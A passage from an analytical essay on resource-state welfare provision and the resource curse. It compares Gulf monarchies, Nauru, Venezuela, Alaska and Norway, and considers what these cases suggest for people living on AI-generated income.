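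Botswana offers some evidence that a country need not already be rich to use resource income well. It was among the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966, a year before prospectors found a major diamond deposit at Orapa. Its elected governments used the income to build schools, clinics and roads, although inequality remained very high. In 2024, with diamond revenue falling, voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and it gave up power peacefully. But Botswana's parliament was barely older than its diamond industry. Anyone who credits the country's success to older institutions therefore has to point to the public assemblies of its chiefdoms, whose influence is much harder to measure than that of a parliament or tax system.

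## What comparative studies and experiments show about rents and accountability

Because there are few comparable resource states, some researchers pool data from a hundred or more countries, and others run experiments that randomly assign who faces a tax. Most of this work studies democracy or accountability rather than health, schooling or poverty, so only part of it bears on how secure provision is.

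### Oil and the survival of autocracies

The modern statistical debate began with Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, which covered 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated

D = 0.25·D₅ − 0.035·oil − 0.046·minerals + 0.92·ln(income) + other terms

D is the democracy score and D₅ is the score five years earlier. Oil and minerals are exports as a percentage of GDP, and income is per person, all measured five years earlier. The other terms control for the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the year. Fuel exports were about 45 per cent of GDP in Kuwait, Angola and Nigeria in the mid-1990s, so the model predicts that oil alone lowered their scores by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops did not have this effect. This fits rentier theory, because farming employs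 many people and most of its income goes to growers rather than the state.

When Ross added a term for the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. But he reports in a footnote that oil was no longer significant with country fixed effects, which in practice compare each country only with itself at other times. The original finding therefore came mostly from differences between countries, and countries such as Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil.

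Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the claim that resource income makes countries less democratic by using records going back to 1800 to track changes within each country. More oil income was followed, if anything, by slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries separately. Democracy tended to fall as resource income rose in only eight, the two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

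Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that oil may be holding a state back even as it becomes more democratic, if similar states without oil are democratising faster. Comparing Venezuela only with its own past would miss this effect. They also argue that most of the historical record is uninformative, because no country produced $100 or more of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even then, foreign companies took much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated its contracts. One estimate they cite puts governments' share of the profit at 50 per cent in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974.

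The table gives their figures for the yearly chance of a transition to democracy, using two thresholds for oil production per person.

| Years | Under $100 | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–80 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Small yearly differences add up over those 22 years. At the later rates, an autocracy producing less than $100 of oil per person would have had a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic at some point in the period, compared with 15 per cent for one producing more than $500.

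Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change, because the records of it are too poor. The estimated effect also depends heavily on the year they assume it began. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the break came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Even with the later date, they calculate that oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores within oil-producing countries.

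Most other researchers have found an effect in the same direction. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) cites a statistical summary of 29 studies in which oil had a negative and robust effect on democracy. He also reports that Joseph Wright and colleagues found that oil deterred democratic transitions between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. Wright and his colleagues noticed that part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic.

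Sceptics also suspect that causation runs the other way, with autocrats pumping more oil. Ross answers that investors avoid undemocratic and violent countries, which therefore tend to explore less and extract more slowly. If so, the usual comparisons should understate any harm from oil.

Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, accept that oil affects politics but doubt that its effect is the same everywhere. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Africa's record is mixed, and South-East Asia's producers include both democracies and durable dictatorships. Smith and Waldner conclude that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some new democracies elsewhere to survive.

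Smith and Waldner argue that survivorship bias distorts the evidence from the Gulf, because the sample contains only the states that lasted. Oil and British protection helped very small sheikhdoms such as Qatar become separate states, when a larger neighbour might otherwise have absorbed them. The sample therefore contains several tiny monarchies with oil but hardly any without it, and researchers may attribute to oil what was due to the kind of state that oil preserved. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they no longer find a resource curse.

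There is fairly strong evidence that oil, on average, helped autocracies last after about 1980, but this evidence is a much weaker guide to any particular country. It also concerns only regime type. A study of regime survival would count both Oman and Equatorial Guinea as oil-rich autocracies that endured, even though child mortality was far lower in Oman.

### Oil, welfare and the GDP control

Eibl and Hertog list studies that associate resource income with lower spending on health and schooling, higher child mortality and lower secondary enrolment. Most of these studies control for GDP per person, but Michael Herb pointed out in 2005 that this is a mistake because oil itself raises GDP.

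Suppose two countries, Petra and Fabra, each start with an income of $2,000 per person and 80 child deaths per thousand births. Petra discovers oil, its income rises to $10,000, and child deaths fall to 50. Without oil, Petra would still have had 80 deaths, so oil prevented 30 deaths per thousand births. Fabra reaches $10,000 over several decades by building factories, training workers and extending its schools and clinics, and its child deaths fall to 20. A researcher who controls for GDP compares the two countries at $10,000 and wrongly concludes that oil caused 30 deaths per thousand births.

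The two answers differ because the control removes the benefit that comes through higher income. In general,

total effect = direct effect + (effect of oil on income × effect of income on deaths)

Oil adds $8,000 to Petra's income, and Fabra's history implies that each extra $1,000 goes with 7.5 fewer deaths. The total is therefore 30 + (8 × −7.5) = −30. The first term, 30, still shows how much less Petra has achieved with its money than Fabra. It measures how well a government uses its wealth, but not whether its people would have been better off without the oil.

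Most researchers cannot observe how an oil-rich country would have developed without oil, so the best available substitute is to control only for conditions that existed before the discovery. Eibl and Hertog report that the few studies that do this, including one by Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui in 2013, find that resources improve human development.

Dividing resource income by GDP creates a related problem. A poor country has a small GDP, so the same amount of oil makes it look more dependent. Ross notes that the United States produces more oil per person than Nigeria, but Nigeria exports its oil because it is too poor to use much of it. Early studies that measured exports as a share of GDP, including his own 2001 study, therefore tended to make poverty look like a consequence of oil.

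Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc (2023), in *Natural Resources, State Ownership, and Economic Development*, measure resource income per person. They find that a country with 1 per cent more of it has a GDP per person about 0.1 per cent higher, so doubling resource income goes with a GDP per person about 7 per cent higher. They also find that countries with more resource income have less poverty and score higher on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

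These gains are less impressive than the summary suggests. A one standard deviation rise in resource income goes with a rise of only 0.01 standard deviations in the index. The index includes income, which oil raises directly, and this leaves little room for any improvement in schooling or health. The poverty result is hard to believe as stated. Brückner and colleagues write that 1 per cent more resource income lowers the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day by about one percentage point, which would mean that a 20 per cent rise could end such poverty in a country where a fifth of people are that poor. If resource income enters the equation as a logarithm, as in their analysis of GDP, a one-point fall would require resource income to rise to about 2.7 times its former level.

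Researchers on democracy have the same dispute, since richer countries also tend to be more democratic. Ross's 2001 model includes the effects of both income and oil exports. He imagines a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, which discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. The extra $500 per person raises its predicted democracy score, but the oil exports lower it, for a net loss of 0.93 points after five years. If the country had started with an average income of $8,000, it would lose only 0.16 points. Herb thought the two effects might cancel out. Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad, who estimated the income effect differently, concluded that the harm to democracy was larger.

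The claim that oil generally reduces welfare rests largely on a faulty comparison. There is less evidence that oil improves welfare than that it raises GDP, and an average effect near zero could easily include both generous and neglectful states, as Eibl and Hertog's results on threatened rulers suggest. A 2009 study by Kevin Morrison, cited by Ross, found that non-tax revenue was associated with higher social spending in autocracies but with lower taxes on elites in democracies, which is the reverse of what the formal models of neglect would predict.

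Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure how much people had received, not how long they could rely on it. Venezuela's poverty rate in 2007, for example, would have counted in oil's favour.

### Whether taxpayers demand more

Historians of England and France have found much evidence for rentier theory's link between taxation and demands for accountability, but there is less evidence for it in the Middle East. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes in his 2001 article, found that heavy taxation there had led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but hardly ever to demands that governments account for their spending.

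Survey evidence supports the theory but does not establish it. Eoin McGuirk's study of 15 African countries, which Ross summarises, found that as resource rents rose, people saw tax enforcement as less strict and expressed less demand for democracy. But other things may have changed at the same time. For example, the government may have become more popular because it had more to spend.

In a field experiment published in 2013, Laura Paler randomly assigned 1,863 villagers in Blora, a district of Java in Indonesia, to treatments that presented public money either as taxation or as a windfall. According to Ross, the taxation treatment made people monitor their officials more, while the windfall treatment did not. Because the assignment was random, differences in education or political interest are unlikely to explain the result. The experiment shows that the source of public money can affect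 how closely people watch it, at least for a while.

The political scientist Lucy Martin found something similar in laboratory games in Uganda. One player acted as a leader who divided a common fund, and another as a citizen who could give up some money to punish a leader who kept too much. Citizens punished more readily when the fund came from a tax on money they already held than when it came from outside. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a sum more than failing to gain it. But she and other colleagues also compared taxes with oil revenue and foreign aid in a larger set of experiments in Ghana and Uganda, and found little consistent difference in how much people wanted to hold leaders to account. Many participants seem to have regarded all public money as theirs.

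A real tax campaign in the Congolese city of Kananga provides a harder test. The government sent collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods to ask for a property tax that almost nobody had paid before. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) reports that residents of these neighbourhoods became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, even though fewer than one household in eight paid. Being asked to pay may therefore matter as much as paying, perhaps because a collector's visit shows people that the state knows they exist and wants something from them.

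These experiments measure what citizens do, while studies of local government come closer to showing whether governments respond. Martínez (2023), in *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance*, compared two sources of revenue in Colombian municipalities. Property tax revenue rose when officials updated the land register, and oil royalties rose and fell with the world oil price. Extra tax revenue improved local public services more than the same amount of royalties did, and royalties were associated with more disciplinary cases against local officials. The result fits the theory that taxpayers' vigilance improves government, but it could also arise because royalties are less predictable, which makes it harder to plan a school or hire a nurse.

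Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied Brazilian municipalities that received oil money. According to Ross's account of their 2013 paper, recorded spending on public goods and services rose, but much of the money went missing, most likely through patronage and embezzlement. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues studied federal transfers to Brazilian municipalities, which, like oil money, are not paid directly by local people. A 10 per cent increase in transfers was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that federal auditors found. It also helped mayors win re-election and lowered candidates' education levels.

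Voters in these places could have removed the mayors. Ross lists seven studies of local government, in countries including Argentina, Brazil, India and the United States, and in all of them windfalls helped elected officials stay in office. In one of the Brazilian studies, the advantage lasted only one election. Voters may have been rewarding mayors for visible spending until they noticed how little had reached them.

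Experiments give modest support to the idea that taxing people makes them more demanding, though studies in Ghana and Uganda produced null results. The evidence that these demands improve services is weaker and comes mainly from local governments, where mayors spend money from a national state that can audit them, a check that emirs don't face. The people studied also lived in countries that already taxed them in some way, so their reactions may not predict how Qataris would respond to a first income tax, particularly since Qataris ranked freedom from tax well below schools and health care when asked which benefits they would keep.

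The Brazilian findings are the most directly relevant to welfare, because residents did not receive services for which municipalities had recorded spending. The findings cover years when revenue was rising. None of these researchers tested whether, after a large loss of income, governments that taxed their residents protected schools and clinics better than those that relied on royalties.

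## What made provision secure or insecure across the cases

Comparing individual states gives the best evidence on which governments keep providing for people after a large loss of income. In the table, a change in the ruler's interest includes a change of ruler.

| State | What changed | What the government cut | What it protected | Who bore the loss | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
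| Oman, since 1970 | Ruler's interest in 1970; revenue after 2014 | Fuel subsidies after 2014 | Schools, clinics, household water prices | Drivers, businesses | Armed rebels until 1976; later, protesters |
| Equatorial Guinea, 2023–26 | Revenue | Capital spending | Day-to-day spending, fuel subsidy | Unclear; most people already received little | Taxi drivers |
| Saudi Arabia, 2015–18 | Revenue | Energy and water subsidies; allowances, later restored | Basic pay; poorer citizens, through cash | Foreigners, businesses, some citizens | Public employees, to some extent |
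| UAE, 2011–16 | Revenue | Fuel, electricity and water subsidies | Citizens' cheaper water | Mainly foreigners | Citizens, through complaints |
| Bahrain, 2015–26 | Revenue | Fuel subsidies; gas subsidies for firms | Citizens' water and electricity prices | Foreigners, businesses | Citizens, through unrest |
| Qatar, 2026 | Revenue | Construction, foreign aid, departments' running costs | Salaries | Contractors, aid recipients | Almost nobody |
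| Brunei, 2014–20 | Revenue | Construction, recruitment | Existing jobs and services | Young jobseekers | Almost nobody |
| Kuwait, 2024–26 | Both | Citizenship of tens of thousands | Benefits of remaining citizens | Mostly naturalised citizens and their families | Assembly, until 2024 |
| Nauru, 1990s–2005 | Revenue, then savings | Wages, electricity, access to bank deposits | Very little | Almost everyone | Voters; landowners, in court |
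| Venezuela, 2003–26 | Both | General price subsidies, real wages, later food boxes | Food boxes, for some years | Most people; opponents also lost jobs | Voters, at some personal risk |
| Iraq, since 1990 | Revenue in 1990; rulers in 2003 | Size, variety and frequency of rations | The ration itself | Kurds and deserters' families, later most recipients | Voters and clerics, after 2003 |
| Turkmenistan, 2004–19 | Ruler's interest, later revenue | Health care, pensions, free utilities | Prestige construction | Rural people and pensioners, later all households | Almost nobody |
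| Alaska, 2016–26 | Revenue | Dividend | Fund's principal | All residents, especially the poor | Voters, legislators, litigants |
| Norway, since 1996 | No comparable loss | Nothing comparable | Fund and public services | Nobody in particular | Voters, unions, taxpayers |

### Savings per citizen

Qatar fits this explanation best. Its fund holds about $1.43 million for every citizen, and the government kept salaries almost intact while gas income collapsed. According to The National, the Emir credited earlier efforts to build reserves, reduce debt and budget cautiously, though he was judging his own policies. Qatar may need its savings even after the Strait of Hormuz reopens, because 17 per cent of its liquefied gas capacity is out of action and repairs will take three to five years. If oil and gas revenue stayed 17 per cent below its 2025 level, the shortfall would be about $8 billion a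 year, less than 2 per cent of the fund.

Kuwait has $647,000 of savings per citizen, but this did not protect the people whose citizenship the emir revoked. Kuwait spends about $45,000 a year per citizen on salaries and subsidies. Providing at that rate for all 71,059 people in the gazette count would cost $3.2 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of the state's funds. A ruler with savings can avoid cuts but may still choose to make them. Savings also have to last, and Nauru's did not, although its trust was worth more than A$100,000 per inhabitant in 1991.

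A government with less money saved can borrow for a time instead. In early 2026 the Saudi government kept pump prices steady and increased capital spending by 56 per cent despite a large deficit, and credit markets hardly reacted, according to the Semafor opinion column *Saudi Arabia's sizable deficit is a risk worth taking*. Lenders' confidence depends partly on the pipeline to the Red Sea. Capital Economics estimates, according to Khaleej Times, that closing the pipeline for the rest of the year would widen the deficit by about 1.5 per cent of GDP.

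### Fear of organised opposition

The threat of revolution may explain provision in Oman, where Qaboos built schools and clinics while revolutionaries were trying to overthrow him. But Turkmenistan's new president restored pensions in 2007, and Qatar has provided generously for decades, without facing a revolutionary movement.

Eibl and Hertog argue that every Arabian oil state encountered revolutionary movements sooner or later, and that rulers expanded welfare in response even where there was no colonial presence or palace coup. This could explain welfare provision in Qatar, where rulers may have been reacting to dangers they saw in neighbouring countries. But if a threat to a neighbour counts, nearly every Gulf ruler was always under threat, and the explanation becomes almost impossible to disprove.

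Whether opposition is peaceful or violent may also matter. A 2017 study by Mazaheri, which Eibl and Hertog cite, looked at yearly changes in welfare since 1990 and found that oil had a positive effect where protests were peaceful and a negative effect where they were violent. Oman does not fit that pattern, because it expanded services rapidly during a war.

Fear better explains why rulers introduce benefits than why they keep them. The Saudi government announced its huge welfare package during the uprisings of 2011 and raised fuel and water prices less than five years later. Frightened rulers may also exclude some people from benefits. Eibl and Hertog note that governments often punish separatist regions by withdrawing public services, as Saddam did to the Kurdish north.

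### Elections and courts

In 2012, Iraq's cabinet restored the food ration within days of cancelling it, a few months before provincial elections. Nauru and Venezuela also held elections, yet their people lost far more than Qataris, who had no comparable check on their rulers.

These cases do not show that elections are useless. Qatar had vastly more savings per citizen in 2026 than Nauru had by 2004, so the difference between them may reflect money as much as votes. Venezuelans risked their jobs if they petitioned for a recall vote. Voters also can't defend a benefit unless they can see what is happening to it. Nauruans did not have timely accounts of their trust, whereas every Iraqi household would have noticed the end of the ration.

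Courts have protected people only where the law gave them a definite claim. Nauru's landowners had a claim to a particular fund and eventually received money from it. Alaska's law set a formula for the payment to residents, but they had no constitutional right to it, so the court let the governor halve the payment. In Kuwait, the government has barred courts from reviewing nationality decisions.

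### The form of the benefit

Public salaries seem hardest to cut, because employees notice a cut at once and work alongside others with the same grievance. Qatar reduced construction and running costs much more than pay, and Brunei stopped hiring but kept its existing staff. But Nauru's government left its employees unpaid when it ran out of cash, and President Niyazov of Turkmenistan dismissed 15,000 health workers by order.

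Subsidies have been easier to reduce. Gulf governments raised energy prices after the fall in oil prices "with relative ease and without much public opposition so far", according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Economic Adjustment and Reform in the Context of a Rentier State*. They had less reason to cut subsidies in 2026, because doing so would have angered people and made up for little of the lost oil revenue. Jason Tuvey of Capital Economics, cited by Báo Mới, considers the extra cost of subsidies manageable for most Gulf governments and much smaller than their loss of oil revenue.

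Provision of food in kind has been secure in some states but not in others. Iraqi governments kept a ration that nearly everyone received, while Venezuela's government let deliveries of food boxes dwindle. Cash payments are easy to adjust, and the Alaskan legislature adjusts its payments every year.

Officials can also single people out more easily with a registered payment or a ration card than with a low pump price. However, Daoud cites a 2024 newspaper report that Kuwait planned to raise fuel prices for foreigners only.

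### Foreign backers

Bahrain's neighbours bailed it out in 2018, which helped its government postpone cuts for citizens. But foreign support does not guarantee generous provision. Before 1970, Sultan Said of Oman had British support for years and spent almost nothing on his people. Eibl and Hertog accept that a backer may press for better services to keep a country stable, or may supply enough help for a ruler to rely on repression. Their main results also hold for governments that do not depend on foreign support, so a backer is not necessary for generous provision.

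Aid to countries without large oil incomes has also had mixed results. Daoud credits foreign aid with preventing a currency crisis in Jordan, although Jordan's trade deficit is worse than Egypt's. The United States has pledged Jordan $1.45 billion a year from 2023 to 2029, roughly 3 per cent of Jordan's GDP. Egypt received $48 billion from the Gulf states between 2011 and 2022 and still had two currency crises.

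Backers mainly protect the government they support. Bahrain's rescuers, for instance, could prevent a default and still require higher electricity bills in return.

### Four ways provision fails

Provision can fail because the government cuts payments, attaches conditions, removes people from the list, or loses the money that pays for it. Some of these failures don't show up in budget figures. Suppose a state pays 1,000 people 100 each and wants to save a tenth of the cost. It can pay everyone 90, or strike off 100 people and pay the others in full. Spending falls from 100,000 to 90,000 in both cases, but the average payment stays at 100 if people are struck off. If the state instead keeps paying everyone and warns that critics will lose their money, neither total spending nor the average payment changes. And if the state is wasting its savings, payments can continue in full until the savings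 run out.

Savings and credit protect best against benefit cuts, because they make cuts less necessary. Elections and organised recipients make cuts politically difficult, but they work less well when the alternative to a cut is a new tax, as in Alaska, or when officials can let quality decline without announcing it, as in Iraq.

A government's savings do not protect people from having conditions attached to their benefits, since a rich government can afford to reward loyalty generously. People are safer if officials cannot easily cut off an individual's benefit, or if an independent court can order payment. A secret ballot protects people only when they vote, not when they sign a petition or collect a ration.

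Removal from the list of recipients is especially hard to reverse, because people who lose citizenship usually lose their vote with it. They need protection beforehand, through a legal status that the government cannot revoke without a court's consent. Elections protect people less against removal than against general cuts, since the remaining voters may gain from sharing with fewer people. In Kuwait, a lobby of citizens helped keep the courts from ruling on revocations. Foreign residents in the Gulf were never eligible for most benefits.

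The money itself is safest when rules restrict withdrawals, as in Alaska, and the fund has published accounts and outside supervision, as Nauru's new fund does. These safeguards don't oblige a government to share the income, and they would not have saved Venezuela's oil production, which depended on skilled staff and maintenance. Norway is protected against more of these failures than any other state in the table, through its elections, taxes and cross-party agreement on its fund, but it has not faced a loss like Qatar's.

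### Limits of the comparison

Fourteen cases are too few to separate five explanations. If each explanation is either present or absent in a state, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, more than twice the number of states. The cases are also not independent, since six are neighbouring monarchies that export to the same markets, had similar dealings with Britain and can copy one another's policies.

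Most of the states in the table are well known for something striking, such as a collapse, a purge or unusual generosity. The table omits Azerbaijan, Gabon, and Trinidad and Tobago, which also depend heavily on oil or gas. If such countries mostly trim benefits a little in bad years and restore them later, the table makes provision look more volatile than it usually is.

The figures are also uneven. Alaska publishes every dividend it pays, so its cuts are easy to measure, whereas news of a cut in Turkmenistan may depend on an anonymous interview. Open states can therefore look less reliable than they are when compared with secretive ones. Even for Qatar, The National reports that two forecasts issued about a week apart differed widely, with the World Bank expecting a contraction of 20.9 per cent in 2026 and the IMF one of 15.6 per cent. Capital Economics complains that Gulf governments publish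 too little about their finances and spending plans.

Several of the shocks were also too short to test long-run security. Suppose a state has a 2 per cent chance of severely cutting benefits each year. It has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding such a cut for ten years (0.98¹⁰), but only a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for forty (0.98⁴⁰). Many insecure states would therefore go a decade without a severe cut. Qatar has so far kept its main benefits through two quarters of severely reduced income, but this is very weak evidence of what a Qatari now starting work will receive in old age.

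## What the cases suggest for people supported by AI income

Writers on AI have drawn a more pessimistic lesson from resource states than the cases support. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most paid work at least as well as people, could leave most people in the position of citizens in a badly governed oil state. The title refers to the "resource curse", the claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. AI rents are the income above cost that would go to whoever owned or taxed AGI systems.

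### From lost wages to lost schools

Drago and Laine argue that companies will stop recruiting junior staff because AI does their tasks more cheaply, and that automation will then move up through management. They imagine a system that does one employee's work for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 per cent. A company that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs.

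As wages shrink, governments collect less income tax and rely more on taxing AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. *The Intelligence Curse* says Saudi Arabia gets 75 per cent of its revenue from oil, and treats a shift towards a similar revenue mix as a sign that the curse has taken hold.

The government then has less reason to spend money on people. In Drago and Laine's account, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. Schools, roads and courts pay for themselves when they make taxpayers more productive, but they no longer do so once AI does the work. A state that spent its AI taxes on a basic income might also fall behind rivals that spent theirs on more AI. Parents might still want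 human teachers, but nobody in power would gain by funding the schools.

The conclusion does not quite follow from these steps. They show that people would lose their value as workers and taxpayers, but voters could still insist on schools that brought in no revenue. Drago and Laine partly accept this, since they call democracy a likely precondition for escaping the curse. Their pessimism about autocracies depends on the further claim that AI would also make revolt hopeless.

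### Taxes, soldiers and judges

Much of the case for that further claim comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a state that gradually needs fewer people to fund it, guard it or run its courts, without anyone planning to take power from the public.

Their argument about taxes resembles Drago and Laine's. They also argue that soldiers and police, who come from the population they control, can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Autonomous weapons would not refuse, and AI surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew. People now draft, interpret and enforce the law with some discretion. If AI took over much of this work, the law might become too complex for people to use without AI's help.

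The cases support the point about soldiers best. Dubai and Iraq, for example, both favoured the families of people in the security forces. The point about courts is less convincing. Kuwait's emir removed nationality decisions from the courts by decree, without AI, so human judges had not been much of an obstacle.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution could make matters worse, because people who live on payments from the state lose economic influence over it while the state gains influence over them. Venezuela's Homeland Card and Iraq's ration cards gave officials this kind of influence, though a low petrol price does not.

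### How well the analogy fits the record

Drago and Laine's figures count against their account of the resource curse. They put resources at about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If reliance on resource revenue were the main cause of neglect, Saudis would be the worst off, and Norwegians and Congolese would fare about equally. But 73.5 per cent of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, which the World Bank passage that Drago and Laine quote attributes to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. They also cite Congo's $24 trillion in minerals, but no government can spend minerals that are still underground.

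They describe large safety nets in rentier states as occasional, but these are common in the states with the most resource income per citizen. All six Gulf monarchies and Brunei have provided generously for decades. Equatorial Guinea is the clearest exception.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) go further in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, writing of the oil states Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, as Oman's low child mortality and the large Saudi public payroll indicate. Many foreign workers in both countries are poor, but they are not citizens. In Venezuela, the statement would have been roughly right in 2023, but fewer than a third of households were extremely poor in 2025. The error does not affect the technical case for their tax, but it weakens their argument for urgency,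 which is that governments funded by AI will soon lose all incentive to help anyone.

Drago and Laine also rely heavily on Eibl and Hertog's untested assumption that oil-rich rulers will by default enrich a small circle. They accept that threats of revolt can make such rulers more generous but give three reasons not to rely on this: the ruler still has an incentive to neglect people, he can return to repression once the danger passes, and AI will help him detect and defeat the next revolt. Oman kept providing for its people for four decades after its war, which is evidence against the second reason. Only the third reason is specific to AI, and it can't be tested on any existing state.

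The Gulf's foreign workers pose a more basic problem for the argument. Being useful has gained them little, because they have no political standing and employers can easily replace them. Belonging to the group a ruler feels obliged to provide for has mattered more, and AI would not automatically end that obligation.

Other writers doubt the resource curse itself. *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?*, a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, raises the possibility that resource wealth goes with faster growth on average and has no consistent effect on the quality of institutions. Its writer had long believed in the curse, began to reconsider after reading a 2009 paper by Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad, and remained undecided. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, rejects the idea that rising oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing, citing the United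 States, Australia, Chile and Norway. That argument concerns industry and has little bearing on whether a government will look after people it does not need.

Stevens, Lahn and Kooroshy (2015), in *Resource Curse Revisited*, argue that the resource curse is "alive and active", though not inevitable. But they accept that the Gulf states are "certainly more prosperous than they would have been without oil and gas". They warn that these states remain highly vulnerable because they still depend on oil and gas revenue. For people who might live on AI income, this is the more useful warning, because it separates how much they would receive from how long they could count on it.

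Critics of the resource-curse theory often cite Norway, and Drago and Laine agree that it succeeded, through "excellent governance alone". They doubt that many countries can copy it, and quote the economist Steinar Holden, who, like Karl, stresses that Norway's institutions were older than its oil industry. But Norwegians also kept working and paying high taxes, so their government never stopped needing them. Norway is therefore weaker evidence for optimism than either side acknowledges, because its experience does not show that good institutions survive when people's work loses its value.

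*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) offers a more hopeful comparison. It suggests it "may be too fatalistic" to think that a basic income would rest on a fragile political balance, because nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the disabled and the elderly. This is good evidence that democracies can support people who don't work. However, today's pensioners can vote, and the workers who pay for them expect to be old one day, whereas the owners of AI companies would not expect to live on a basic income.

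### Kuwait as a world without work

Bryn Barnard, in *Kuwait: a model for a world without work?*, treats Kuwait as a trial run for a society in which machines do everything. Barnard, an artist who taught at an international school there for five years, compares Kuwait's migrant workers to robots. He writes that absenteeism is common in citizens' government jobs, and that investigators found one employee who had drawn a salary for over a decade without turning up.

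Barnard found his Kuwaiti students creative, but some could not tie their own shoes, and many paid other people to do their coursework. He also describes high rates of obesity and diabetes. Yet some Kuwaitis have used their free time and secure incomes well. The country has a thriving television industry and internationally known artists such as the painter Shurooq Amin, although her exhibitions are regularly shut down in Kuwait. Kuwait ranked 30th in the 2025 World Happiness Report.

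Barnard's memories of teaching at an international school are weak evidence about Kuwait as a whole, and diet or poor schooling may explain some of what he saw. He also describes elections as frequent and hard fought, but Kuwait has had no elected assembly since May 2024. Even people who make excellent use of a life without work may have no way to protect the income that pays for it.

His history of the country's migrants is more telling, because it shows that the economy's dependence on Palestinian labour did not protect the Palestinians. They built much of modern Kuwait, he writes, and about 400,000 eventually settled there. After some of them backed Iraq's invasion in 1990, the emir expelled them and brought in workers from Asia and other Arab countries.

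### How AI income would differ from oil income

Oil runs out, whereas AI income might keep growing. Stevens and colleagues regard oil revenue as an exchange of resources below ground for cash above it. A state living on AI earnings would not be using up a deposit, so it could spend more of its income without ending up like Nauru. But oil rulers have some reason to educate people and build other industries, because they know they will eventually need other revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that reason.

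AI rents could also disappear while the use of AI kept growing. Suppose a company charges $10 for a service that costs it $4 to provide, including a normal profit. If competitors learn to offer the same service, the price falls towards $4 and the $6 of rent disappears, along with any tax on it. Customers gain from the lower price, but a government that had promised to pay a basic income out of that tax would have to find the money elsewhere.

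Cheap AI services would make some kinds of provision more secure. If an AI tutor or a medical diagnosis costs almost nothing, a government saves very little by withdrawing it. Housing is different, because AI cannot make more land in a city. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models the price of such scarce things. Suppose people have resources of 100, apart from land, and spend 60 on goods that AI can make. If AI reduces that spending to 30, they have 70 left for everything else instead of 40, and in Song's model land rents rise by the same proportion, 75 per cent. If people instead buy so much more of the cheaper goods that their total spending on them rises, land rents fall. Song used AI extensively to develop the model and has not tested it on real data, so it only illustrates how a payment that once covered the rent might stop covering it.

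Oil money usually reaches a government directly, but AI income would arise first in companies, several of them in the United States. This favours the public there, because the country already has courts, elections and a tax system, as Norway did before its oil income arrived. However, a company cannot move an oilfield abroad, while Irwin and colleagues note that multinationals already avoid tax by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying. If a handful of them paid most of a country's taxes, they would have the leverage over government that a much larger number of taxpayers once had.

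Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would make provision for the public less secure. If Sultan Said of Oman had commanded an automated army that obeyed only him, he might have defeated the 1970 coup and gone on neglecting his people. The public could gain slightly, since a ruler who no longer had to buy soldiers' loyalty would have more to spend on everyone else, but he would also have less reason to do so.

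People outside the countries that own or tax AI would be in the weakest position. Like the Gulf's foreign workers, they would have no claim on the rent. But those workers earn wages because the Gulf needs their labour, and many send money home. If AI did that work, their families would lose that money and still have no claim on the rent. Foreign governments might send aid, as richer Gulf states have to Bahrain and Egypt, but they would do so for their own reasons and could stop.

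### The ruler's choice with cheap provision and little fear

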